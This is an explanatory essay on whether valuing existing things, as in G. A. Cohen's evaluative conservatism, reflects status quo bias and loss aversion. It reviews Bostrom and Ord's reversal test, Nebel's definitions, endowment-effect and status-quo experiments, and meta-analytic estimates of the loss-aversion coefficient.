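# Status quo bias, loss aversion and the reversal test: is valuing existing things a bias?

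## What does it mean to call a preference for existing things a bias?

Evaluative conservatism is the view that people have some reason to preserve existing valuable things even when they could replace them with things of equal or greater value. It has little to do with party politics, and its best-known defence, *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), is by a socialist, the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Psychologists and economists have found that in ordinary choices people tend to favour whatever is already in place and to react more strongly to losses than to gains. They call these tendencies biases, and critics suspect that evaluative conservatism merely rationalises them. Whether the word "bias" is a criticism here depends on how one defines it and on exactly what the conservative claims.

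Suppose a town owns a statue worth 100 on some agreed scale of value. A sculptor offers to break it up and use the stone, which is the last of its kind, for a new statue worth 105. Someone who wants to maximize value accepts, because the swap adds 5. A conservative may refuse. If her conservation premium, the margin by which a replacement must beat the original before she accepts it, is 10, she keeps the old statue when the new one would be worth 105, is indifferent at 110, and swaps for anything worth more than 110. In Bader's (2013) review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the conservative replaces an existing thing of value x with one of value y only when y − x > Δ(x), where Δ(x) is the premium.

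The figures 100 and 105 have to include everything else that might favour leaving the statue alone, such as its age, any rarity, any affection the townspeople have for it and the cost of demolition. A value-maximiser can count all of these, so if the 100 leaves them out, the maximiser may well keep the statue too, and there is no disagreement to discuss. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that in many of the cases that seem to favour conservatism, the old thing is worth more once its history and rarity are counted. Sass also gives the maximiser a second reply, which is harder to answer. People who are told that the old statue is worth less may still think of it as worth more, and then report the resulting judgment as a conservative intuition.

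### Cohen's two ways of valuing

Cohen's principle gives only one reason among others, so someone can have reason to keep the old statue and still be right, all things considered, to replace it, as Jacob Nebel (2021) explains in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*. The principle applies to things with final value, meaning value for their own sake and not as a means. It covers institutions, cultures and persons as well as works of art. Money has no final value, so if you pick up a stranger's ten-dollar note just as one of yours blows into the stranger's hands, neither of you has anything to regret.

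Cohen describes two ways of valuing something for more than the amount of value in it. In the first, *valuing the valuable*, a person values a thing as the particular valuable thing it is. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this with a case in which Michelangelo has carved *David* from a unique material and could destroy it to make an *Eve* that everyone agrees would be more beautiful. On Cohen's view, he should leave *David* alone because it has particular value. Cohen argues that anyone who happily trades a fine statue for a slightly better one has treated the first as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", valuing it only for the beauty it holds.

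*Valuing the valued* concerns things that matter to a person because of her relation to them. Here the example from Pugh and colleagues is a wedding dress. It may be nothing special as a dress, and still the offer of a finer one gives the bride no good reason to part with it. Cohen calls this personal value. Such a reason belongs mainly to the bride, whereas the reason to spare *David* does not depend on anyone's particular tie to it. (Cohen sketches a third idea more briefly: people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to their aims.)

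It is unclear how much of the feeling about *David* comes from its bare existence. Pugh and colleagues vary the story so that Michelangelo has enough material left over to carve *Eve* without touching *David*. As soon as he finishes *Eve*, he thinks of something better, which he could make only by destroying *Eve*. Pugh and colleagues find the case for sparing *Eve* much weaker than the case for sparing *David*, although both works exist and are beautiful. They conclude that *David*'s long history with its admirers explains much of the difference, and that this history falls under personal value. Someone who shares their reaction should expect the bare existence of a newly finished statue to add only a little to the case for keeping it.

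Cohen's readers also disagree about what the 10 points are. Bader takes Cohen to be adding value to the existing statue, so that it counts for 110. Pugh and colleagues think it more plausible that Cohen is describing the right way to respond to a statue worth 100. Although Bader doesn't read Cohen this way, he finds the second approach more promising, because giving a thing extra value still treats it as a container for value.

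The premium of 10 is invented, and Cohen doesn't specify a real one. He declined to say how much the conservative reason should count against others, in a draft quoted by Harry (2007) in *The Truth in Conservatism* on the blog Crooked Timber, because philosophers like him care more about "what ingredients should go into the cake than about the proportions". Harry objected that the relative weight of values is a philosophical question too. His objection matters for the charge of bias because, without a stated premium, almost any refusal to swap is compatible with the principle, including refusals that come from mere reluctance to change.

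Cohen sets one limit on the conservative reason, holding that justice always overrides it. Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that injustice and harm have negative value, so a principle about preserving valuable things gives no reason to preserve them in the first place. Real situations mix valuable things with injustice. Ancient Egypt, for example, had both the pyramids and slavery. Nebel believes that in most such cases the injustice matters more, and that people who rightly end it may still have something to regret.

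### The psychological terms

The *status quo* is the current state of affairs. What counts as current can depend on the description. Nebel notes that for a Coca-Cola drinker, it may be the branding more than the taste. A *reference point* is the state against which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses, and it is often the status quo. The town that already has the old statue sees the swap as a loss of 100 and a gain of 105. A town with an empty plinth that is offered either statue sees two possible gains and takes the larger.

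The *endowment effect* is the finding that people value a thing more once it is theirs.

*Loss aversion* means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Economists measure it with a coefficient, λ, which is how many times as much a loss counts as an equal gain, so a λ of 1 means no loss aversion. If the townspeople have a λ of just 1.1, losing the old statue weighs 110 with them, and they keep it because the new one offers 105. They would swap only for a statue worth more than 110, which is also the conservative's threshold, so this decision alone can't distinguish them from her. A choice about replacing a statue worth 200 would distinguish them if her premium stayed at 10, since her threshold would be 210 and theirs 220. But the premium might grow with the value of the thing, and Bader raises as an open question whether it does.

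*Omission bias* means judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. It too favours keeping the old statue, because that requires no action, whereas somebody would have to destroy the statue to replace it.

A preference for the current state may come from loss aversion or omission bias, but it can also have innocent causes. In *The Reversal Test*, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) explain how loss aversion could produce it. Most changes bring some gains and some losses, so a person who overweights the losses will turn down changes that would do more good than harm. Innocent causes include the costs of switching, uncertainty about the alternative, and the effort of thinking the matter through. For example, a country may keep its old units of measurement because conversion would be expensive, which is a reason not to switch even if its citizens are not loss averse.

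### Two definitions of status quo bias

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as "an inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". By this definition, a preference for the way things are is status quo bias only if it is a mistake. So they allow that someone who becomes attached to a gift and refuses to exchange it may be responding rationally to what she likes. They are concerned with errors in ethical judgement, where a person judges one outcome better than another because it is the current one.

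Nebel defines status quo bias without mentioning irrationality, as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, where "because" refers to what moves the person. He offers a rough test, which is whether she would still have the preference if she learned that the outcome was not the status quo. Dropping the preference would be good evidence of the bias, while keeping it because she thinks the option better on other grounds would be good evidence against. Nebel does not require that being the status quo is her only motive. He points out that researchers explain the bias by loss aversion and other motives, and that a person choosing the current option is hardly thinking only about its being the status quo.

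The conservative with her premium of 10 has status quo bias by Nebel's definition, because her preference for the old statue depends on its already being there. If she were choosing between the same two statues for an empty plinth, she would take the one worth 105. But we can't tell whether she has the bias by Bostrom and Ord's definition without first settling whether there really is a reason to preserve existing things.

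This makes it possible to win the argument by definition, without addressing whether to keep the statue. A critic can use the definition that includes irrationality, cite experiments in which people favour the current option, and declare conservatism a case of status quo bias. But the experiments only show a pattern of choice, and the irrationality comes from the critic's definition. A conservative can likewise argue that her preference rests on a reason, that a bias by definition does not, and that she therefore cannot be biased.

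Cohen uses "bias" in a further sense when he describes the conservative attitude as a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", meaning a partiality he thinks right. He also argued that Bostrom and Ord's paper does not apply to his view. As Nebel reports, he pointed to a paragraph in which they consider only whether the consequences of a change would be good, whereas his own principle is not about promoting good consequences. Nebel rejects this exemption, and Pugh and colleagues are not wholly persuaded by Cohen's reply to the worry about bias. The limited scope of one article does little to exempt Cohen's view, because a psychological tendency that distorted judgements about which outcome is better could equally distort judgements about what people have reason to preserve.

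Nebel's definition is the better starting point because an experiment can show that people have the tendency he describes while leaving open whether it leads them into error. In practice, Bostrom and Ord also separate these two questions. They concede that it is "hard to prove irrationality or bias", treat the psychological evidence as grounds for suspicion, and then apply the reversal test to particular judgements.

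### The debunking argument

A debunking argument holds that a judgement deserves less trust because of what causes people to make it. Against evaluative conservatism it runs like this:

1. People tend to prefer an option because it is the current state of affairs.
2. This tendency would lead people to judge that the town should keep the old statue, whether or not there is any good reason to keep it.
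3. The case for evaluative conservatism rests on judgements of that kind.
4. Therefore those judgements support conservatism less than they appear to.

Premise 1 is empirical as long as "tend to prefer" does not imply that the preference is rational or irrational. If it implies irrationality, conservatives will reject the premise whatever the experiments show.

Premise 2 is also mostly empirical. Loss aversion with a λ of 1.1 could produce the conservative's verdict, but we need separate evidence that it does so when people think about a statue they will never own. Bostrom and Ord make a similar extension in bioethics, arguing that because status quo bias affects many areas of human thinking, there is some reason to suspect it in ethical judgements too. The premise also contains a philosophical assumption, in the words "whether or not". A conservative can reply that people lean towards existing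 things partly because they notice a genuine reason to keep them.

Premise 3 is philosophical, since it concerns what supports the theory. According to *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), Cohen motivates his thesis by judgements about a range of hypothetical cases. He also argues that swapping treats a valuable thing as a mere vessel for value. Nebel, in the later of his two papers, agrees that people should not care about such things only for the sake of their value, but denies that this is enough to make the swap wrong. If you owned a dress that had belonged to Princess Diana and lost it in acquiring another of hers, equally valuable in the same way, you might value each dress for its own sake and still have no more to regret than if both had been merely useful. If Nebel is right, Cohen's thesis depends more on the judgements about cases, and premise 3 looks stronger.

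The conclusion also depends on a philosophical claim that critics often leave unstated: a judgement loses credibility if something unconnected with its truth would have produced it anyway. Even if we accept this claim, the argument does not settle whether conservatism is true. A passenger who believes the plane is unsafe because she is afraid of flying has a bad reason for her belief, but the plane may still have a fault. Bostrom and Ord also acknowledge that the people they accuse of favouring the old could accuse them of favouring the new.

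The judgements may lose more support for one of Cohen's two kinds of value than for the other. Pugh and colleagues call the conservative bias "suspiciously similar to status quo bias", and think this worry is stronger for particular value than for personal value. They do not say why, but their examples suggest a reason. The bride can cite her wedding to support her preference, while someone who defends *David* for its particular value, setting aside its history, can cite only its beauty and its existence, and the imagined *Eve* would be more beautiful.

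## What do experiments on current options and owned goods show?

The debunking argument starts from the empirical premise that people tend to prefer an option because it is the current state of affairs. Psychologists and economists have mostly tested this by describing the same options to different people while varying which one is already in place, or by giving people an object and seeing what they would accept in exchange for it. The results support the premise fairly well for ordinary choices. They are less direct evidence about conservatism, since most of the experiments concern investments, job offers and coffee mugs, which few people value for their own sake.

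### Choices with and without a status quo

For *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students, most of them first-year MBA students, a questionnaire about imagined decisions. In the neutral version of one question, the student inherits a large sum of money from a great-uncle and chooses one of four investments: a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. In the other versions, the great-uncle leaves a portfolio already invested largely in one of the four, and the student decides whether to change it. The question states that taxes and commissions are insignificant. No student answered more than one version of a question, so the study compares different groups.

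These are the percentages who chose some of the options when a question offered four:

| Option | When it was the status quo | Neutral version | When another option was the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal bonds | 47 | 32 | 21 |
| Moderate-risk company | 39 | 32 | 29 |
| 70% of a safety budget to cars, 30% to highways | 52 | 18 | 16 |
| A red car | 53 | 22 | 15 |

The groups were small, with only 19 students seeing municipal bonds as the status quo, and the differences for the moderate-risk company could easily be chance. The evidence for a status quo effect rests on how regularly the pattern recurs across questions with two, three and four alternatives. In these, 46 of 66 options were chosen most often when they were the status quo, less often in the neutral version and least often when another option was the status quo.

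Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the results in two equations. If a proportion N of students choose an option in the neutral version, about 0.17 + 0.83N choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83N choose it when another option is the status quo. If two options would split the students evenly in the neutral version, about 59% choose whichever one is made the status quo. The totals would be the same if one student in six always took the status quo and the rest chose as they would have anyway, or if every student leaned slightly towards it. Unpopular options gain most from being the status quo. An option that attracts 10% in the neutral version rises to about 25%, while one that attracts 90% rises only to about 92%.

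In two further questions, students chose an amount. In one, they played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers, and were told how much the previous commissioner had given the town. Students told 100,000 acre-feet gave the town 153,000 on average, and those told 300,000 gave it 200,000. In the other, students played the head of a consulting firm choosing between an older and a newer office building, where the new landlord would pay the moving costs. Those in the older building would pay about 10% more to move to the newer one, while those in the newer building wanted a discount of about 22% to move to the older one, with both percentages calculated on the same base.

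These answers were unpaid, and the choices were hypothetical. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also always listed the status quo first, so some students may have favoured it because it was at the top. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) estimated that the original study had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. They repeated four of the questions online with two groups of 311 and 316 Americans and put the options in random order. People chose an option more often when it was the status quo in the questions about the safety budget, the investments and a choice of college jobs, most consistently in the budget question. The effect nearly vanished in the question about car colour.

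Xiao and colleagues suggest a reason for the exception. To change the colour of a car on order, the buyer only has to tell the dealer, and she knows what she will get. Leaving a college job could mean moving house and making new friends, even if the question doesn't mention it. If they are right, some of what looks like status quo bias in the other questions is a sensible response to difficulties and uncertainties that participants assume a change would bring.

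The three questions that held up showed status quo bias again in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), in which a chatbot put them, along with three questions on other effects, to 1,648 people. A more demanding conversation beforehand strengthened the biases in some of the questions, which suggests that people stick with the current option partly to save effort. Since Pilli and Nallur picked questions that had already replicated, their result provides little evidence about how general the bias is.

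### Insurance, pensions and electricity

Real decisions have higher stakes, but they also give people more reasons to keep what they have. Samuelson and Zeckhauser examined the health plans of 9,185 Harvard employees in 1986. Blue Cross/Blue Shield had dominated in 1980, and newer plans had since drawn many people away. Among employees aged 42 to 51, about 43% of those enrolled since before 1980 had Blue Cross, compared with about 23% of new enrollees of the same age. In a typical year, fewer than 4% of all employees changed plans.

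Some of the older employees may have kept their health plans because they liked their doctors. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that kept the free choice of physician, 466 of its members moved to it in the first year, far more than moved to any rival. Retirement savings are better evidence of inertia, because changing how they are invested doesn't mean leaving a doctor. Members of the main American pension scheme for university teachers could change the split of their future contributions between bonds and shares free of charge. After an average of 12 years, only 28% had done so.

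Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, surveyed around 1,500 Californian households about their electricity supply. Some had much more reliable service than others. Each household ranked six combinations of reliability and price, one of which was its present service. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) reports that 60.2% of the high-reliability group ranked their own service first, and 5.7% preferred the other group's service at a 30% lower rate. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% ranked their own service first, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service at a 30% higher rate.

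Households with reliable and unreliable electricity service had similar incomes and used similar amounts of electricity, so it is unlikely that both groups were getting what suited them. But nobody assigned the service at random. Kahneman and colleagues concede that people with frequent power cuts may have learned to cope with them. A household that has bought lamps and a camping stove loses less in a power cut and has less reason to pay to avoid one. Its preference then depends on the service it is used to, but it has not misjudged the value of electricity.

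Car insurance offers a cleaner comparison because two American states set opposite defaults. Drivers in New Jersey got a cheap policy with a limited right to sue unless they paid for the full right, while drivers in Pennsylvania got the full right unless they gave it up for a lower price. Xiao and colleagues cite figures showing that about 20% of New Jersey drivers bought the full right and about 75% of Pennsylvania drivers kept it. In an earlier experiment with hypothetical versions of the two schemes, 23% bought the full right and 53% kept it. Drivers probably feel little affection for a legal default, but they may take it as a recommendation, and many may never have considered the alternative.

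### Mugs, pens and chocolate

The endowment effect can appear within minutes. In an experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, one group of students received a decorated mug for filling in a questionnaire and another received a large bar of Swiss chocolate. Each student could then swap by holding up a card marked "Trade". About 90% kept what they had. Because the groups were equal in size and assigned at random, about half the students should have wanted to swap, regardless of which gift was more popular. If 70% of students prefer mugs, then 30% of the mug holders and 70% of the chocolate holders would prefer the other gift, so half of all students would want to swap.

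Most of the students may have cared so little which gift they had that the bother of raising a card stopped them from trading. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, ran markets that largely answer this objection. They first let 44 Cornell students trade tokens that the experimenter would redeem for a sum that differed from student to student. Theory predicted 11 trades in each round, and the students made 12, 11 and 10, so they understood the rules and the procedure did not discourage trade.

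The experimenters then gave half the students a university mug that sold for $6 in the bookshop. They again predicted 11 trades in each of four rounds, but the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2. The median owner would not sell below $5.25, while the median buyer would pay only $2.25 to $2.75. The gap was similar for pens. Over four such experiments, students made 91% of the predicted trades for tokens and 31% for goods. Because the students disagreed widely about what a mug was worth, a trading fee of 25 cents would have prevented few trades.

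We can't tell from these prices alone whether owners were reluctant to sell or buyers were reluctant to spend. In another experiment, Kahneman and colleagues added a third group, the "choosers", who had no mug and picked between a mug and a sum of money at each price. Choosers and owners faced the same decision, since each could go home with either the mug or the money. The median owner wanted $7.12 to give up the mug, while the median chooser preferred the money from $3.12 upwards. The median buyer would pay $2.87, close to the choosers' figure, so most of the gap between owners and buyers comes from owners' reluctance to give up the mug.

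Owning a thing may not make it seem more attractive. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues describe in their 1991 review, half of a class of 63 students received pens. When offered a pen or two chocolate bars, 56% of the pen owners chose the pen, against 24% of the others. But when both groups rated several gifts, the owners rated the pen no more attractive than their classmates did. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that ownership mainly adds to the pain of giving a thing up, which is how loss aversion would explain the owners' choices.

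Refusing to trade a mug is a little like the conservative's refusal to replace a statue with one she grants would be better, but the similarity doesn't help her much. A mug owned for ten minutes has hardly any final value and, unlike the wedding dress, no history with its owner. The experiments therefore show people holding on to things that Cohen gives them little or no reason to keep. His principle does fit the token result, since he too sees no reason to hold on to something that is only worth the money it brings.

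### Does the effect survive training and experience?

In an experiment with 74 students in Canada, the median seller's price for a mug was 3.8 times the median buyer's in the first market and 1.8 times by the fourth and fifth. Trade rose a little but stayed below half the predicted amount. Kahneman and colleagues saw no sign that students learned to set the same price whether buying or selling, though their own figures are less clear-cut.

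Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler suspected that much of the gap between selling and buying prices came from misunderstanding. People used to haggling may ask for more than they would accept, even when the rules make it best to state their true price. In an experiment published in 2005, Plott and Zeiler explained the pricing procedure at length, gave participants paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. The gap for mugs disappeared. An experimenter who hands someone a mug may seem to be recommending it, so in later work Plott and Zeiler also changed how participants received their gifts. The reluctance to swap largely went away too.

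Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (2011) repeated Plott and Zeiler's procedure and likewise found no gap between buying and selling prices for mugs, but they did find one for lottery tickets. Careful instruction therefore does not remove the effect in every case, which makes it hard to attribute all of it to confusion.

In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List gave people at a sports memorabilia market one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped. Ordinary visitors swapped much less often than that, while professional dealers came close to it. List later found that experienced traders also freely swapped mugs and chocolate bars, which they did not deal in. The dealers' swaps of memorabilia alone might not count against the endowment effect, because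 Kahneman and colleagues never expected it for goods held for resale.

A review by Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt (2014) combined the results of several dozen studies and found that sellers on average ask well over what buyers offer. The gap is smaller for ordinary market goods than for things people rarely buy, such as environmental benefits, and it is smaller among experienced participants. The gap is real under common procedures, but its size depends heavily on the procedure, the good and the person. Researchers still disagree about how much of it comes from ownership itself.

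Both sides in the dispute over conservatism can use List's result. Critics can say that experience corrects an error. Cohen could answer that a dealer's job is to treat things as interchangeable, so it is unsurprising that he stops minding which one he has. But this answer is more convincing for paintings than for chocolate bars, which few people value as particular objects.

### Keeping things as they are, or doing nothing?

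In nearly all the questionnaire studies, keeping the current option also meant doing nothing, as when the heir leaves the portfolio alone or the driver ignores the insurer's letter. In *Status-Quo and Omission Biases* (1992), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron separated the two by describing situations that would change unless somebody acted. Their participants tended to prefer inaction even when it brought the change, and they reacted more strongly to a bad outcome when someone's action had caused it. This suggests that some of what researchers had called status quo bias was omission bias, as Bostrom and Ord also note. Some later studies cited by Xiao and colleagues found evidence that the two biases operate independently.

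Omission bias favours the conservative choice only when that choice requires no action. Suppose a town has signed a contract under which a sculptor will break up an old statue on Monday unless someone phones to cancel. A person with omission bias would not call, but a conservative would have a reason to. Judgements about cases like *David*, in which Michelangelo must destroy one thing to make another, do not distinguish omission bias from conservatism, because both favour inaction.

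### Rating things higher because they exist or are old

Experiments by Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and their colleagues bear more directly on the charge against Cohen, because they asked people how good something was, not whether they would give it up. In *The Existence Bias* (2009), participants rated a state of affairs more favourably when they believed it was the existing one. The experiments in *Longer Is Better* (2010) varied how old participants believed a thing to be. People thought better of acupuncture the longer they believed it had been in use, and they rated the taste of a chocolate higher if they believed it had been on sale for decades. Xiao and colleagues describe these tendencies as assumptions, often made without thinking, that existing and longstanding things are good.

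Age can be a sensible guide to quality. People have at least had the chance to abandon a treatment that is two thousand years old, so a participant who knows little else about acupuncture may reasonably take its survival as a good sign. The chocolate rating is much harder to defend this way, because the participant is tasting the chocolate and needs no indirect evidence of its quality.

These results threaten conservative judgements in a different way from the mug experiments. Cohen's conservative accepts that *Eve* would be more beautiful than *David* and keeps *David* regardless, so she need not think that existing makes a statue better. But someone who reads about the case may not hold the stipulated values fixed, and may still feel that the famous old statue must be better. The longevity effect would also produce the contrast between *David* and the newly finished *Eve* that Pugh, Kahane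 and Savulescu attribute to personal value, and nothing in their example favours either explanation.

### Error or attachment?

The best evidence of error in these experiments comes from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students. Their portfolio was imaginary, so it had no sentimental value. When the researchers explained the results afterwards, most students accepted that the group had favoured the status quo but doubted that they had done so themselves. Those who had noticed the wording said it should not make much difference, so by their own standards any influence it had was a mistake. A conservative would not disown her preference for an existing valuable thing, because she thinks its existence gives her a reason to prefer it.

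Even these results have a few possible explanations other than bias. An heir may assume that his great-uncle invested sensibly, and a commissioner may assume that her predecessor knew something about the town's water. The car colour question leaves the least room for such reasoning, and its effect failed to replicate. The other results may still reflect error, but the purest form of the bias, a preference for the current option with nothing else to recommend it, has weaker support than the literature's reputation suggests.

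Bostrom and Ord have the mug owners in mind when they allow that attachment to a gift need not be irrational. This concession supports the bride's attachment to her wedding dress more than it supports sparing *David* for its particular value. It is also limited when the attachment is someone else's, because a person can overestimate how attached other people are to what they have, and so overstate the harm in changing it.

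Samuelson and Zeckhauser also describe a small German town that the West German government had to relocate because it stood on a deposit of lignite. Planners offered the residents many layouts for the new site, and they chose one very like the winding streets they were leaving. Samuelson and Zeckhauser treat this as status quo bias, because the old layout had grown up without a plan and was probably inefficient. They add that the residents might have kept any centuries-old layout. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the residents were wrong, just as a bride isn't wrong to keep her wedding dress because she would have kept any other dress she had been married in.

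## How strong is loss aversion, and what does it explain?

Psychologists and economists usually explain people's preference for the current option by loss aversion. Textbooks often report that people give a loss about twice the weight of an equal gain. If so, critics of conservatism have a simple explanation for why the town keeps its old statue. Researchers now disagree about that figure. One average from a large dataset is close to 2, but a later analysis of the same data puts the figure so close to 1 that there may be no loss aversion at all. Researchers also disagree about whether loss aversion makes owners reluctant to trade.

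### From loss aversion to status quo bias

Tversky and Kahneman (1991) built the standard model for choices that involve no risk. Its central assumption is loss aversion. In the simplest version, an option x contains amounts x₁ and x₂ of two goods, and the person starts from a reference point r with amounts r₁ and r₂. She scores the option by adding up its gains and losses:

U(x, seen from r) = R₁(x₁) + R₂(x₂)

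For each good i:

Rᵢ(xᵢ) = uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(rᵢ), if xᵢ is at least rᵢ

Rᵢ(xᵢ) = λ × [uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(rᵢ)], if xᵢ is less than rᵢ

Here uᵢ is the ordinary value of the good, and λ multiplies only the losses. If λ is 1, the score is the difference in value between the option and the starting point, so the starting point doesn't affect which option scores best.

If the old and new statues are treated as two separate goods, worth 100 and 105, and λ is 2, a town that has the old statue counts its loss as 200. Swapping scores 105 − 200 = −95 and keeping the old statue scores 0, so the town refuses the swap. It would accept only if the new statue were worth more than 200. If the town had started with the new statue, it would also refuse to swap, since that would score 100 − 210 = −110.

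The same people with the same values therefore keep whichever statue they already have, which is status quo bias in Nebel's neutral sense. If the statues are worth a and b, this happens whenever b/a lies between 1/λ and λ. When λ is 2, the town keeps its statue unless the other is more than twice as good.

The mug prices imply a λ of similar size, since owners asked for about 2.3 times what choosers thought a mug was worth. If buyers had felt the money they spent as the same kind of loss, they would have offered less than half the choosers' figure, but they offered nearly as much. If loss aversion explains these prices, it seems to apply to the mug and hardly at all to the money.

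A λ of 2 makes people far more resistant to change than a conservative with a modest premium. When the town loses a statue worth 100, loss aversion produces a premium of (λ − 1) × 100, so a λ of 2 gives a premium of 100, compared with our conservative's 10. If the new statue were worth 150, our conservative would make the swap and think her loss-averse neighbours mistaken to refuse it. Cohen did not specify the size of the premium, but someone can share his objection to trading a fine statue for a slightly better one without thinking that a replacement must be twice as good.

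These figures depend on what people count as the loss. Suppose the town compares the statues feature by feature. The old one scores 70 for craftsmanship and 30 for its likeness to the person it portrays, and the new one scores 50 and 55. The totals are still 100 and 105, but the town sees a loss of 20 in craftsmanship and a gain of 25 in likeness. With a λ of 2, the swap scores 25 − 40 = −15. The town would accept only if the gain in likeness exceeded 40, giving the new statue a total score above 120. If the townspeople care only about the total amount of beauty in the square, the swap is a gain of 5 with no loss, and even very loss-averse people should accept it.

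So a critic who explains a refusal by loss aversion has to say what people think they are losing. The premium reaches 100 only if they count the old statue as a separate thing whose loss the new one's beauty doesn't cancel. Cohen thinks people should see it roughly this way, since he objects to treating a statue as a container for an amount of beauty. But counting the statues separately isn't enough to produce a refusal. With a λ of 1, the town still swaps, because 105 is more than 100.

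### The same outcome as a gain and as a loss

The reference point can shift when only the wording changes. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in 1981 with a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, which Bostrom and Ord use to illustrate how loss aversion can lead to status quo bias. One group of participants chose between these programmes:

- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

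A second group read the same story with different descriptions:

- Under Programme C, 400 people die.
- Under Programme D, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die.

Programmes A and C are identical, as are B and D, yet 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome and only 22% of the second group did. The word "saved" encourages people to compare the outcomes with everyone dying, so each survivor counts as a gain, whereas "die" encourages them to compare the outcomes with nobody dying.

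The reversal comes from the way value flattens as amounts grow. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) hold that each further gain adds less than the one before, and that each further loss likewise hurts less than the one before. A formula that they fitted to choices between bets in a later study, which values an amount x at x to the power 0.88, shows the effect:

| Description | Certain outcome | Gamble | Preferred option |
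|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved, valued at 106 | One third of the value of 600 saved: 93 | Certain outcome |
| Deaths | 400 deaths, valued at −195 | Two thirds of the value of 600 deaths: −186 | Gamble |

The deaths row leaves out λ, but including it would not change which option is preferred, because it would multiply both −195 and −186. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that λ cancels out when every outcome is a loss, so only a choice that mixes gains with losses can reveal it. People with a λ of exactly 1 would make the same choices in the disease problem. The problem is therefore weak evidence for loss aversion, though Bostrom and Ord offer it as an example. It does show that wording can change the state from which people measure gains and losses.

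Bostrom and Ord give two examples from outside the laboratory. Credit card companies lobbied for shops to call the difference between cash and card prices a "cash discount" rather than a "credit card surcharge", presumably because customers mind a surcharge more than they miss a discount. Physicians' and patients' preferences between surgery and radiation for lung cancer varied markedly depending on whether researchers described the results in terms of survival or mortality.

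These results are harder to defend as reasonable than a preference for an old statue, because programmes A and C are the same programme, while the two statues are different objects. The best defence is that participants took the descriptions to mean different things. David Mandel (2014) argued that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and he found that the effect disappeared when the wording made the numbers exact. Later experimenters who also removed the ambiguity still found the effect, so this defence probably explains only part of it.

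### How large is λ?

Researchers mostly estimate λ from bets. If someone values money in proportion to its amount and gives equal weight to equal chances, she accepts a coin toss to win G or lose L when G is greater than λ × L. Her λ is therefore G/L for a bet she is indifferent to. One common test offers coin tosses with a win of $6 and a loss that rises from $2 to $7. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026), a paper mainly about loss aversion in language models, works through a case in which $5 is the smallest loss refused. λ then lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and the paper uses the midpoint, 1.35.

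Kahneman and Tversky introduced loss aversion in 1979 as part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. The psychologist Eldad Yechiam (2018) argues that researchers read too much into the early evidence. He says the 1979 paper asserted loss aversion without reporting an experiment to test it, and that older studies found people overweighted very large losses but often not small ones. The standard estimate, a λ of 2.25, comes from a 1992 paper. It was the median for 25 graduate students at elite American universities choosing between hypothetical lotteries.

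*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combines 607 estimates from 150 papers published or circulated up to 2017, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It estimates a mean λ of 1.955, a little below 2.25 and far above 1, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

Estimates vary widely around the average. In the 2021 version, they range from 0.04 to 23.46, with a median of 1.69 and a raw mean of 1.97. People within a study differ too. In the 85 cases where researchers reported both the mean and the median of their participants' λ, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, so a minority of very loss-averse people raised the means. Brown and colleagues compared the studies by type of participant, reward, method and continent, among other things, and these accounted for only 14.4% of the variation between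 estimates.

Other reviewers have reached lower figures. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) combined 33 studies of how consumers choose brands and found a λ of 1.49, or 1.73 with a fuller model. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart fitted one model to the raw data from 17 articles about bets and found a λ of 1.31. Only six of their 19 data sets showed statistically significant loss aversion. Yechiam and Zeif (2025) re-analysed the data of Brown and colleagues. Yechiam and Tarabeih report a λ of only 1.07 from this re-analysis, not significantly different from 1, for bets with gains and losses of equal size that participants did not see in a set order.

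| Source | Evidence | λ | Value a new statue must exceed to replace one worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman (1992) | 25 students, hypothetical bets | 2.25 | 225 |
| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates, mostly from bets | 1.96 | 196 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt | Brand choices | 1.49 to 1.73 | 149 to 173 |
| Walasek and colleagues | Raw data from bets | 1.31 | 131 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | Bets with equal gains and losses, unordered | 1.07 | 107 |

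The last column assumes that people apply the same λ to statues as to money and count each statue as a separate good.

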